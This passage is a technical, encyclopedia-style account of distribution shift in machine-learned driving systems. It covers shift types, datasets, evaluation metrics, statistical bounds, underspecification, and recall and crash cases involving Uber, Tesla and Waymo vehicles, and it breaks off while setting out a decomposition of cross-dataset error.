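# Distribution shift and out-of-sample robustness in machine-learned driving systems

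## Learned driving systems and the ways their data can shift

A learned driving system is vehicle software that learns some or all of its behaviour from recorded examples instead of hand-written rules. Its developers record hours of driving with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), label what the recordings contain, and fit a model to them, nowadays nearly always a neural network. They then score the model on more recordings. On the road, the system may encounter streets, weather, vehicles and driving habits that look little like any of these recordings. Distribution shift is a difference between the statistical make-up of the training data and that of the data the model receives in use.

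### From sensors to steering

For about two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of modules, a design that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. The perception module uses sensor readings to identify the drivable area and list the objects around the vehicle, with the class, position and speed of each. A separate layer locates the vehicle on a map. The prediction module uses the list of objects to forecast the paths they will probably follow over the next several seconds. The planning module uses those paths, the map and the destination to produce a trajectory for the vehicle itself, which the literature calls the ego vehicle. A controller turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

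Prediction and planning both produce trajectories, but they are different tasks. According to Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) in *nuPlan*, a prediction model usually gives several likely futures for each road user because it isn't given that road user's destination. A planner is given its destination and usually produces one trajectory. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into path planning (the way from origin to destination), behaviour planning (decisions under uncertainty about what others will do) and motion planning. Planning was the last module to move from hand-written rules to learning. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues also noted that engineered planners needed a great deal of rework for each new place.

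An end-to-end model replaces the chain of modules with one learned system that runs from sensor input to driving output. The input may include camera images, lidar, the vehicle's own speed, a map and a route command; the output may be steering and throttle, or a trajectory for a controller to follow. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a system as end-to-end when its developers optimise the whole mapping for the final driving task, whatever its internal structure. PilotNet, from 2016, mapped front-camera images directly to a steering angle. UniAD, from 2023, still contains detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its designers organised all of them around planning. Developers use the end-to-end approach because information is lost between modules, and because a detector with a better detection score does not necessarily lead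 to better driving. However, the approach makes failures harder to trace. A tester can run a separate pedestrian detector on images from another city and count its mistakes, but can score a pure camera-to-steering network only on its driving.

End-to-end systems are now in commercial use. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the turning point to 2024, when Tesla replaced the whole stack in its Full Self-Driving software with a single network. They expect models that learn from entire fleets to cope better with unfamiliar situations, though they base this on early operational evidence.

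### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide a dataset into a training set for fitting the model's parameters, a validation set for comparing versions and settings, and a test set held back for a final score. The Waymo Open Dataset, introduced in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), has 798 scenes for training, 202 for validation and 150 for testing. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so splitting by frame would put near-copies of the training images into the test set. Splitting by scene avoids this. Some datasets split by city instead. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) presents a set of labelled pedestrians with 18 cities for training, 3 for validation and 6 for testing.

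Let x be an input to a driving model and y the correct answer. For a detector, x is an image and y the boxes around the objects in it; for a prediction model, x is a road user's past movement and y its future path; for a planner that imitates people, y is what the human driver did. Training examples are draws from a joint distribution p(x, y). If f is the model and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, the expected penalty is R_p(f) = E_p[ℓ(f(x), y)]. The average penalty on a test set estimates it well when the test examples are also independent draws from p. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call the belief that training, test and operating data all share one distribution the "closed-world assumption". If the vehicle encounters examples from another distribution q on the road, its performance depends on R_q(f),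 which a test on data from p does not measure.

Data are out-of-sample if the developers did not use them in training, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different distribution than the training data. Suppose a team trains a detector on drives through Boston. Other Boston drives from the same cars and weeks, held back from training, are out-of-sample but not OOD. Drives through Singapore are both, because traffic keeps to the left and the vegetation, buildings and road markings differ. The dataset in *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) contains both cities, so one could run this comparison within a single dataset. In-between cases are common. For example, Sun and colleagues took their test scenes from a geographical area that they kept out of training, which changed the streets but not the sensors or labelling rules.

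### Covariate, label and concept shift

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines shift most broadly, as any change in the joint distribution, p(x, y) ≠ q(x, y). The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and the usual types of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so p(x) ≠ q(x), but the relation between input and answer stays the same, so p(y|x) = q(y|x). Snow is the standard driving example. A pedestrian in snow is still a pedestrian, but the image has a white background, weaker contrast and missing lane markings. Accuracy can still fall because real models have learned p(y|x) only roughly, and mostly for the kinds of images that were common in training.

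Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, while the appearance of each class stays the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines it as p(y) ≠ q(y) while p(x|y) = q(x|y). This happens when a detector trained in a city dominated by cars is used in a city with many more cyclists, who look the same in both places. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), so the correct class probabilities for an ambiguous image depend on how common each class is. For example, if a distant blur must be either a cyclist or a pedestrian, and both are equally likely to produce it, the probability that it is a cyclist is 10 percent where cyclists make up one in ten of the two groups, and 50 percent where they make up half. A model that keeps using the old frequencies will identify too few cyclists, and a downstream planner may then predict walking pace for a cyclist who is moving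 much faster.

Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes, so p(y|x) ≠ q(y|x). For example, a hand signal might mean "go ahead" in one region and "stop" in another. A response that was correct in the first region would then be wrong in the second, even if the image were identical. Correcting the error requires knowledge of the local convention, not better perception. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest type because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

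Definitions vary somewhat. Hodge and colleagues require p(x) to stay fixed in concept shift, and they illustrate label shift with a class that did not exist in training, which is a harder problem than a known class becoming more frequent. Real changes also tend to mix the types of shift. Snow, for example, alters the image and keeps some cyclists at home. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a car built for American roads and imported to Britain meets different vehicles, weather and road layouts all at once. Shift can also start inside the vehicle, for instance when a camera mount works loose. Naming the physical conditions is therefore often more practical for experiments. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) uses five: type of scene, season, weather, time of day and the mix of other road users.

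### The operational design domain

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, without human supervision, under conditions its manufacturer chooses. These conditions are called its operational design domain (ODD) and cover the roads, weather, light, speeds and traffic the system is designed for. The usual scale of automation runs from level 0, which has none, to level 5, which has no limit on where the system can drive. Up to level 2, a human must supervise throughout, as with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). From level 3, an ADS does the driving inside its ODD. Level 3 systems need a person ready to take over on request, but level 4 systems, such as Waymo's robotaxis, do not.

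Being outside the operational design domain (ODD) is easily confused with being out of distribution (OOD). People specify the ODD, while the training distribution is whatever the data happened to contain, and the two rarely coincide. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its ODD, and nobody has claimed that the detector can read it. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside the ODD, where the maker does claim safe operation, but the model may never have learned it. Restricting where a vehicle drives can keep it away from Chinese signs but doesn't help it recognize the rare European one.

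### The datasets that recur

Much of the published evidence on shift comes from a few public datasets. In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a model on one dataset and test it, without further training, on another collected by a different team. The table draws on a comparison of the datasets of the time by Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, on Sun and colleagues, and on the papers for individual datasets. These papers include *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) and *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), which describes the released version of nuPlan.

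| Dataset | Place | Sensors | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (2012) | Karlsruhe | 4 cameras, 1 lidar | 22 sequences, 1.5 hours |
| Cityscapes (2016) | 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries | Stereo camera | 5,000 finely and 20,000 coarsely labelled images |
| CityPersons (2017) | 27 of the Cityscapes cities | As Cityscapes | 5,000 images, about 35,000 people |
| BDD100K (2017) | New York, San Francisco | Camera only | 100,000 clips, about 1,000 hours |
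| nuScenes (2019) | Boston, Singapore | 6 cameras, 5 radars, 1 lidar | 1,000 scenes, 5.5 hours |
| Waymo Open (2019) | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | 1,150 scenes, 6.4 hours; separate motion data, 574 hours |
| Argoverse (2019) | Miami, Pittsburgh | 9 cameras, 2 lidars | 113 labelled scenes; motion data, 320 hours (763 in Argoverse 2) |
| nuPlan (2021) | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | Cameras and lidar | 1,282 hours, 128 with sensor data |

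Each dataset has its own gaps. KITTI labels only objects in front of the car, and Zhang and colleagues note that its training data come from one city in one season. Karnchanachari and colleagues left heavy rain and night out of nuPlan because these would have degraded their automatic labelling. In nuScenes, 19.4 percent of the labelled frames show rain and 11.6 percent show night. Sensors also differ. Sun and colleagues count an average of 177,000 lidar points per frame in Waymo Open and 34,000 in nuScenes, so the same car at the same distance can have far fewer points on it in nuScenes. Moving between datasets therefore changes the place, the sensors and the labelling practices at the same time.

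### Scoring detection and prediction

A detector assigns a confidence to each box, and the tester sets the minimum confidence for a box to count. A box is correct if it matches a labelled object closely enough. A common measure of the match is intersection over union, the overlap of the two boxes divided by the area (or volume) they cover together. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is 1 minus recall.

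Lowering the confidence required for a detection raises recall but lets in more false alarms, so results at a single setting are not very informative. Average precision (AP) summarises all settings as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Sun and colleagues compute AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ max{P(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr, where P(r) is the precision at recall r and a perfect score is 100. Pedestrian researchers often prefer the log-average miss rate, which averages the logarithm of the miss rate over settings that give between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image; lower values are better. The standard figure in CityPersons excludes pedestrians who are less than 50 pixels tall or more than 35 percent hidden.

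These scores depend on the rule for matching detections to labelled objects. In nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues use the distance between object centres on the ground rather than box overlap, because a small error in placing a pedestrian's box can reduce the overlap to zero. They average AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. AP on nuScenes and AP on Waymo Open therefore measure different things, even for the same detector.

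For prediction, the average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and actual paths over all time steps, and the final displacement error is the distance at the last step. When a model predicts several possible paths, minADE and minFDE count only the error of the closest one. The term "miss rate" is used here too, but it means the share of cases in which the predicted path strays too far from the actual one.

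### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Displacement errors are open-loop measures. They compare the model's output with what the human driver did in a recording, and that output has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions move the vehicle and so change what it sees next. nuPlan supports both kinds of test. In its closed-loop mode, the planner proposes a trajectory, a simulated controller follows it, and the planner then works from the resulting position. Other cars either replay their recorded movements or react according to a simple car-following rule. A replayed car may drive into an ego vehicle that has braked earlier than the human did. Pedestrians and cyclists always replay the recording.

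The closed-loop score for a scenario is a weighted average multiplied by a set of pass-or-fail factors. In the average, Karnchanachari and colleagues give a weight of 5 each to keeping enough time to collision and to progress along the route, 4 to keeping to the speed limit, and 2 to comfort. The factors cover collisions for which the planner is at fault, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic, and failing to make progress. A serious collision can therefore reduce the score to zero even if the ride was comfortable.

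Open-loop and closed-loop results often disagree, mainly because of a distribution shift. An open-loop test uses inputs recorded while a competent human drove, whereas in a closed-loop test the model's own steering affects what it sees next. A small steering error puts the car slightly off centre, where the model has fewer training examples, so its next error tends to be larger. The inputs therefore drift away from p(x) even if the city and weather stay the same. Guan and colleagues add that open-loop scores penalise a safe manoeuvre if the human chose a different one, and that some models score well by extrapolating the vehicle's own motion with little use of the cameras.

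Closed-loop simulation also has weaknesses. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues did not plan to re-create camera and lidar data from the ego vehicle's new position, which limits how well nuPlan can test a planner that works directly from sensor data. CARLA, a widely used simulator, generates images for any position, but they are computer graphics, and moving a model between them and real streets introduces another distribution shift.

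## Why driving on public roads requires performance beyond the training data

A developer can measure a driving model's error on recorded data very precisely, but other road users are affected by its error in new traffic. The first error is a reliable estimate of the second only if the recordings and the new traffic come from the same distribution. The case for demanding more than a good test score is that this condition easily fails in ordinary driving and that a mistake in traffic can seriously hurt people.

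### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose a developer has finished training a model f and runs it on n test examples. Each penalty lies between 0 and 1. For a pedestrian detector, it might be 1 for a missed person and 0 for a person found. Let R̂(f) be the average penalty on the test set and R_p(f), as before, the expected penalty under the distribution p that the training data came from. If the test examples are independent draws from p, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives

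P(|R̂(f) − R_p(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the test score is off by ε or more. If we set the right side equal to a small number δ and solve for ε, we find that the test score lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this margin of error is 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 0.14 points with a million. It does not depend on the size of the network or the training method.

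The assumption about deployment enters at the first step of the proof. Each test penalty has the expected value R_p(f) only because the example came from p. For R_q(f), the error under another distribution q, the best one can write is

|R̂(f) − R_q(f)| ≤ |R̂(f) − R_p(f)| + |R_p(f) − R_q(f)|

More test data from p will shrink the first term on the right but won't change the second, which Hoeffding's inequality does not bound. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a held-out test as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution, so the contract doesn't cover data from anywhere else.

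Even for data drawn from p, the guarantee is often weaker than the size of a dataset suggests, because neighbouring video frames are not independent. If each of the 150 test scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset counts as one independent example, the margin on the error rate is 11 percentage points. Narrowing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million independent examples. Other statistical methods need fewer examples when errors are rare. With 95 percent confidence, a model that makes no mistakes in about 3,000 independent examples has an error rate below 0.1 percent. These methods still depend on the same assumption about p.

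### Error by driving condition

Ordinary changes in driving conditions are enough to make R_q(f) differ from R_p(f). Let c stand for a condition such as heavy rain at night, q(c) for the share of cases that occur in it, and R(f | c) for the model's error there. If every case belongs to exactly one condition, the error in deployment is

R_q(f) = Σ_c q(c) × R(f | c)

A detector might miss 0.1 percent of pedestrians in clear conditions and 5 percent in heavy rain at night. If 1 percent of the pedestrians in the test data appear in heavy rain at night, the overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.149 percent. In a place where that share is 15 percent, the overall miss rate is 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 5 = 0.835 percent, or 5.6 times as high. The increase comes entirely from the different mix of conditions, because the detector's miss rate in each condition is unchanged. This is different from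 overfitting, in which a detector does worse on new data from the same source.

In principle, the developer could use the same sum to predict the miss rate in the new place, weighting the error measured in each condition by that condition's local frequency. However, rare conditions supply few test examples. A test set of 10,000 pedestrians would contain about 100 in heavy rain at night, of whom the detector would miss about 5. The 95 percent confidence interval for a rate estimated from 5 misses in 100 runs from 1.6 to 11.3 percent, so the forecast for the rainier place ranges from 0.33 to 1.78 percent. If the test set lacks a condition altogether, the developer has no estimate to put into the sum. The forecast also assumes that the error within each condition stays constant, although heavy rain on a lit city street and on a dark country road are rather different problems.

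Similar differences appear in closed-loop experiments. Mallak and Maalouf used a simulator that re-creates camera views from real recordings and found that a change from day to night, or from rural to urban roads, reduced the performance of learned driving models by about 31 percent. Moderate rain reduced it by about 7 percent. The effects of combined changes were not additive, and changes of season and time of day were especially harmful together. A developer therefore can't calculate the error for rain at night from separate figures for rain and night.

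### A bound for learning across domains

Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues published the best-known general bound on R_q(f) in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). It applies to a classifier f that gives yes-or-no answers, belongs to a class H of possible classifiers, and is scored by its share of wrong answers:

R_q(f) ≤ R_p(f) + ½ d(p, q) + λ

The first term on the right is the error on the original distribution, which a held-out test estimates.

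The second term measures how different the two distributions look to classifiers in H. Take any two of these classifiers, h and h′, and compare how often they disagree on inputs from p with how often they disagree on inputs from q. The distance d(p, q) is twice the largest gap that any pair can produce:

d(p, q) = 2 × sup |P_p[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − P_q[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|, over all h and h′ in H

Estimating it requires inputs from both places but no labels.

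The last term, λ, is the smallest value of R_p(h) + R_q(h) over all classifiers h in H. It is small if one classifier in H could do well on both distributions. Under concept shift, as with the hand signal whose meaning differs between regions, no such classifier exists and λ is large.

Let h* be the classifier that attains λ. Wherever f is wrong on an input from q, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so R_q(f) ≤ R_q(h*) + P_q[f ≠ h*]. The definition of d implies that P_q[f ≠ h*] ≤ P_p[f ≠ h*] + ½ d(p, q). Since f and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, P_p[f ≠ h*] ≤ R_p(f) + R_p(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

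A safety engineer can't certify a vehicle with this bound, partly because it is far too loose. In the rain example, a class of networks rich enough to recognise heavy rain at night contains two classifiers that disagree on exactly the images that show it. The share of such images rises from 1 to 15 percent, so ½ d(p, q) is 14 percentage points. The bound therefore allows an error rate above 14 percent, while the actual rate is 0.835 percent. If a network can tell two cities apart by their buildings, ½ d(p, q) is close to 1, and the bound allows any error rate.

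A more basic problem is that λ includes an error on q. Estimating λ requires labelled data from the place of deployment, and a developer with enough of that data could measure R_q(f) directly. The developer also needs a sample from q, which is impossible to collect in advance for next winter's traffic. The theorem concerns separate yes-or-no answers on inputs from a fixed distribution, but a moving vehicle's actions affect its later inputs.

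The bound has been more useful as a guide to research. It suggests training a model on internal features that look alike in both places, which lowers the distance term. This can backfire if the right answer depends on features that differ between the places, because λ then rises.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A further difficulty is that a training process could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues call such a process underspecified. They compare it to a set of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions that fit equally well. In a neural network, the random starting weights can determine which model the process returns.

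A second detector might miss 0.14 percent of pedestrians in clear conditions and 1.04 percent in heavy rain at night. If 1 percent of cases occur in heavy rain at night, this detector and the one above both miss 0.149 percent overall, so a developer who looks only at that score has no reason to prefer either. If that share rises to 15 percent, the second detector misses 0.275 percent and the first 0.835 percent. Perhaps the first had learned to rely on sharp outlines, which rain blurs, and the second on patterns of movement.

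D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the more familiar case in which using the wrong cue improves a model's score. In one medical example they cite, an image classifier for skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the labels, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on held-out data. With underspecification, a model that has learned the right cues can score as well as one that has learned the wrong ones, but nothing in the training process favours it.

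The researchers retrained production-grade models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, that left the held-out score unchanged. On stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour, the retrained models gave clearly different results. If a mismatch between training data and use were the only cause, all the versions should have had much the same defects. The researchers did not test driving models, so applying the finding to vehicles is an inference, though a fairly safe one for camera perception, which uses similar networks.

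Road experience with one model is therefore weaker evidence about how its retrained successor will drive, even if the two have the same test score. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each required behaviour. Testers can compare scores between subgroups of the test data, collect a new test set that differs in a known way, or alter single inputs and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. D'Amour and colleagues also report that training a model to meet such requirements does not necessarily lower its ordinary test score.

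### Severe errors, shared faults and no driver

The argument so far applies equally to a photo-sorting app, but traffic is different, first because of the harm a mistake can do. An average miss rate counts a pedestrian on the far pavement the same as one in the vehicle's lane. Safety analysis multiplies each term of the sum by the expected harm of a mistake in that condition. Suppose a missed pedestrian leads to four times as much harm in heavy rain at night, because the car takes longer to stop once it reacts. Increasing the share of rain from 1 to 15 percent then raises the expected harm about tenfold, compared with 5.6 times for the miss rate. A condition can therefore account for most of the harm even if it is too rare to affect the test score much.

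Faults in a fleet are also correlated. Human drivers make a variety of mistakes in a storm, but robotaxis with the same software tend to make the same one. If each of a thousand robotaxis had an independent 5 percent chance of mishandling a storm, about 50 would do so, and rarely more than 70. If they all responded identically, the whole fleet would fail in one storm out of 20 and cope with the rest. The average number of failures per storm is the same, but a city's emergency services would find a thousand failures at once much harder to handle.

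Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo robotaxis drove into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). During widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* This episode illustrates what happens when many vehicles respond to one event in the same way, but IBTimes UK gives no cause, so it is not evidence for or against distribution shift. Two recalls that Waymo issued in November 2026 covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, though shared software also means that one correction reaches every car.

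Finally, a level 4 vehicle has no driver to take over. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, argue that a learned system is safe only up to some measurable amount of shift, beyond which it must stop or hand control to a human. They trained networks to steer around simulated circuits, then brightened or darkened recorded images from those circuits. With 80 added to every pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, the network's steering barely followed the reference, and with 120 added it no longer steered at all. This is a toy experiment with one artificial kind of shift, but it illustrates the problem for a robotaxi, which can only stop when it reaches its limit, and stopping in a freeway lane is also dangerous. The car also needs a runtime monitor to detect when conditions have become unfamiliar.

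### Documented failures and their causes

Distribution shift can therefore make a well-tested vehicle unsafe. The evidence in investigators' and regulators' files is mixed on whether it has done so in practice. Waymo itself wrote the explanations of what caused the Waymo recalls below, because US manufacturers write the recall reports that NHTSA publishes. These recalls involved new software or tighter operating limits, and no vehicle had to visit a workshop.

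In 2018, an Uber test vehicle under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 report that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and it never correctly predicted her path. The board named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management. People pushing bicycles across roads at night may well have been rare in Uber's data, which would fit distribution shift. But the record more directly supports an engineering omission, because the board found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

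In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software performs in reduced visibility, after a Model Y with the software engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The software relies on cameras alone and is supposed to detect when sun glare, fog or dust impairs them and warn the driver. In 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software gave no warning until immediately before impact, and it had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated how the software detects impaired cameras, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

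The record only partly supports treating glare and fog as a covariate shift, in which the image changes but the right answer does not. NHTSA refers to "common roadway conditions", so Tesla's training data may well include plenty of them. An image bleached by the sun may also lack the information needed to find the car ahead, and then another type of sensor might help where more training images would not. The file does document a second failure, in the component meant to recognise impaired vision. An engineering analysis means that NHTSA has found enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains, not that it has established a defect. The agency sent Tesla 24 further requests for information in July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the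 trade site Electrek.

In the United States, drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Its vehicles already had a feature that made them move on if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the vehicles predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and updated all 3,067 vehicles by November 17.

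On this account, the cause was Waymo's change to its own system rather than distribution shift in the usual sense, since school buses and the law had not changed. One could describe the result as a shift between modules, because the module that decides when to move began to receive predictions unlike those it had worked with before. Rerunning old school-bus scenarios on the new release might have exposed this fault, but data about new streets or weather would not have. The explanation may be incomplete. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into whether the update had worked, and most of the violations at issue happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

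**Waymo and flooded roads.** On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater, which swept it into a creek. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026), and another empty Waymo had needed rescue from high water in the city on April 4. The car in the April 20 incident had detected water that it might not be able to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The failure was in the car's response rather than its perception, even though a flood is the sort of rare condition that a training set might lack.

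Distribution shift can also affect a decision module, and few planners will have been trained on many floods on roads with a 40 mph limit. But the report does not attribute the event to distribution shift, and a poorly chosen rule for handling detected water would explain it just as well. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather-related controls and map changes to stop operating when and where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding.

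The best evidence for distribution shift comes from closed freeway lanes. Waymo told NHTSA of six events in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19, in which its vehicles failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. In the Bay Area on May 18, seven of its cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to failing to recognise the zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Failing to recognise signs is what one would expect when a familiar road has an unfamiliar layout. Misplaced priority is a planning error that could occur even with perfect recognition, and Waymo's wording does not make clear how many of the seven cases it explains.

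According to NHTSA, Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25. On November 5, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway service elsewhere. The recurrence is consistent with a fix that worked on the closures Waymo had studied but not on new ones, though it doesn't prove this, because Waymo has described the circumstances only as unusual and was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

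The companion recall involved a failure that looks like distribution shift but may have another cause. It concerned officers directing traffic by hand, a well-known difficulty for learned systems. The Straits Times reported that in the collision behind the recall, the car had followed the officer's directions correctly until something briefly hid the officer from view. This suggests the problem was how the system retains an instruction, rather than an unfamiliar gesture.

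These cases include only things that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They do suggest that a robustness requirement limited to perception would be too narrow. In the flood and, by Waymo's account, at the school buses, the harm came from how the vehicle responded to what it had detected.

### The geofencing objection

Robotaxi operators can reasonably answer much of the argument by pointing to geofencing, which confines their vehicles to a mapped area. If an operator trains and tests on the streets where it carries passengers, p and q should nearly coincide, and a held-out test should be a good guide to performance in service. In the sum over conditions, geofencing sets q(c) to zero for anything the operator can exclude, such as mountain roads or a city with heavy snow. A large fleet also keeps collecting fresh data from those streets. Waymo provides more than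 half a million trips a week, according to a company statement quoted by WPXI.

Restricting a robotaxi to a fixed service area limits where it drives, so its operator can make a stronger claim about that area than about roads in general. But the streets inside the area change over time, as do the vehicles on them and the operator's own software. In the school bus incidents, a new software release was enough to change the cars' behaviour without any change of location.

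Weather is harder to exclude by restricting where vehicles drive. The San Antonio flood happened inside Waymo's service area. An operator can withdraw its vehicles when a storm approaches, as Waymo now does, but only if it has a forecast or recognises the danger in time. Waymo introduced its extra restrictions after the car had entered the water on April 20. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because robotaxis were entering flooded streets.

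Construction can make a well-mapped road unfamiliar overnight. The closures in Phoenix were planned, so better use of closure notices could have kept the cars away, and Waymo's remedy included operational changes of this kind. Such notices can't cover an emergency closure, or cones that a crew has set out differently from the plan. The area where cars may drive can also change at short notice. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that new state rules let emergency officials direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. A car may then have to take a route its operator would not otherwise have chosen.

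Operators also expand beyond their original boundaries. IBTimes UK counted 11 US markets for Waymo in May 2026, and by November it operated in 15 cities, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Operators can also add new kinds of road within a city. Waymo began running robotaxis on Californian freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and the first mass entry into a Bay Area construction zone followed about six months later. Each expansion reopens the gap between p and q that geofencing was supposed to close, at least until the operator has collected and tested on enough data from the new roads.

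### Entering a new city

Public descriptions of how operators handle this step are brief. Paoletto writes that Waymo uses a multi-step process that includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Road testing before the launch gives the company a sample from q while it still has time to act on the results. The usefulness of that sample depends on its size and the conditions it includes. A few dry months of testing, for example, would reveal little about how the vehicles perform when a city floods. If an account lists only the stages of testing, outsiders cannot check what a vehicle must achieve before it moves to the next one.

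The California DMV approved a larger operational design domain for Waymo on November 21, 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The approval added parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and allowed Waymo to deploy a new vehicle called the Ojai. Waymo also needed the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The commission issued its decision on that request on August 14, 2026 (CPUC, 2026), and Waymo expanded its service around Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego the same month.

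To return to freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars recognise roadworks and emergency vehicles, among other things, and react properly to them, CBS News reported. The department will then review the corrections before deciding whether to lift the ban.

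## What a drop on another dataset says about overfitting

When driving software makes more errors in a new city, its operator needs to know why, because the remedies differ. If the model has memorised its training drives, more data from the old city should help. If it has learned patterns that hold only in the old city, it needs recordings from the new one. If the new city is harder for any model, the operator may need better sensors or lower speeds. Overfitting in the strict sense would also reduce performance on new data from the same source as the training data. A model can perform much worse on a second dataset without overfitting in this sense, although researchers often use the term for any such drop.

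### Splitting the drop

Take a model trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B. To separate the causes of a drop, a tester needs five error rates:

- T, the training error, on the examples the model learned from.
- H, the held-out error, on A's usual test set.
- F, the fresh-sample error, on new data from A's source that nobody has used for training or tuning.
- X, the cross-dataset error, on B's test set.
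- O, the error on B's test set of the target-trained reference, which is the same model trained on B instead of A.

Adding and subtracting H, F and O turns the total rise in error into four steps:

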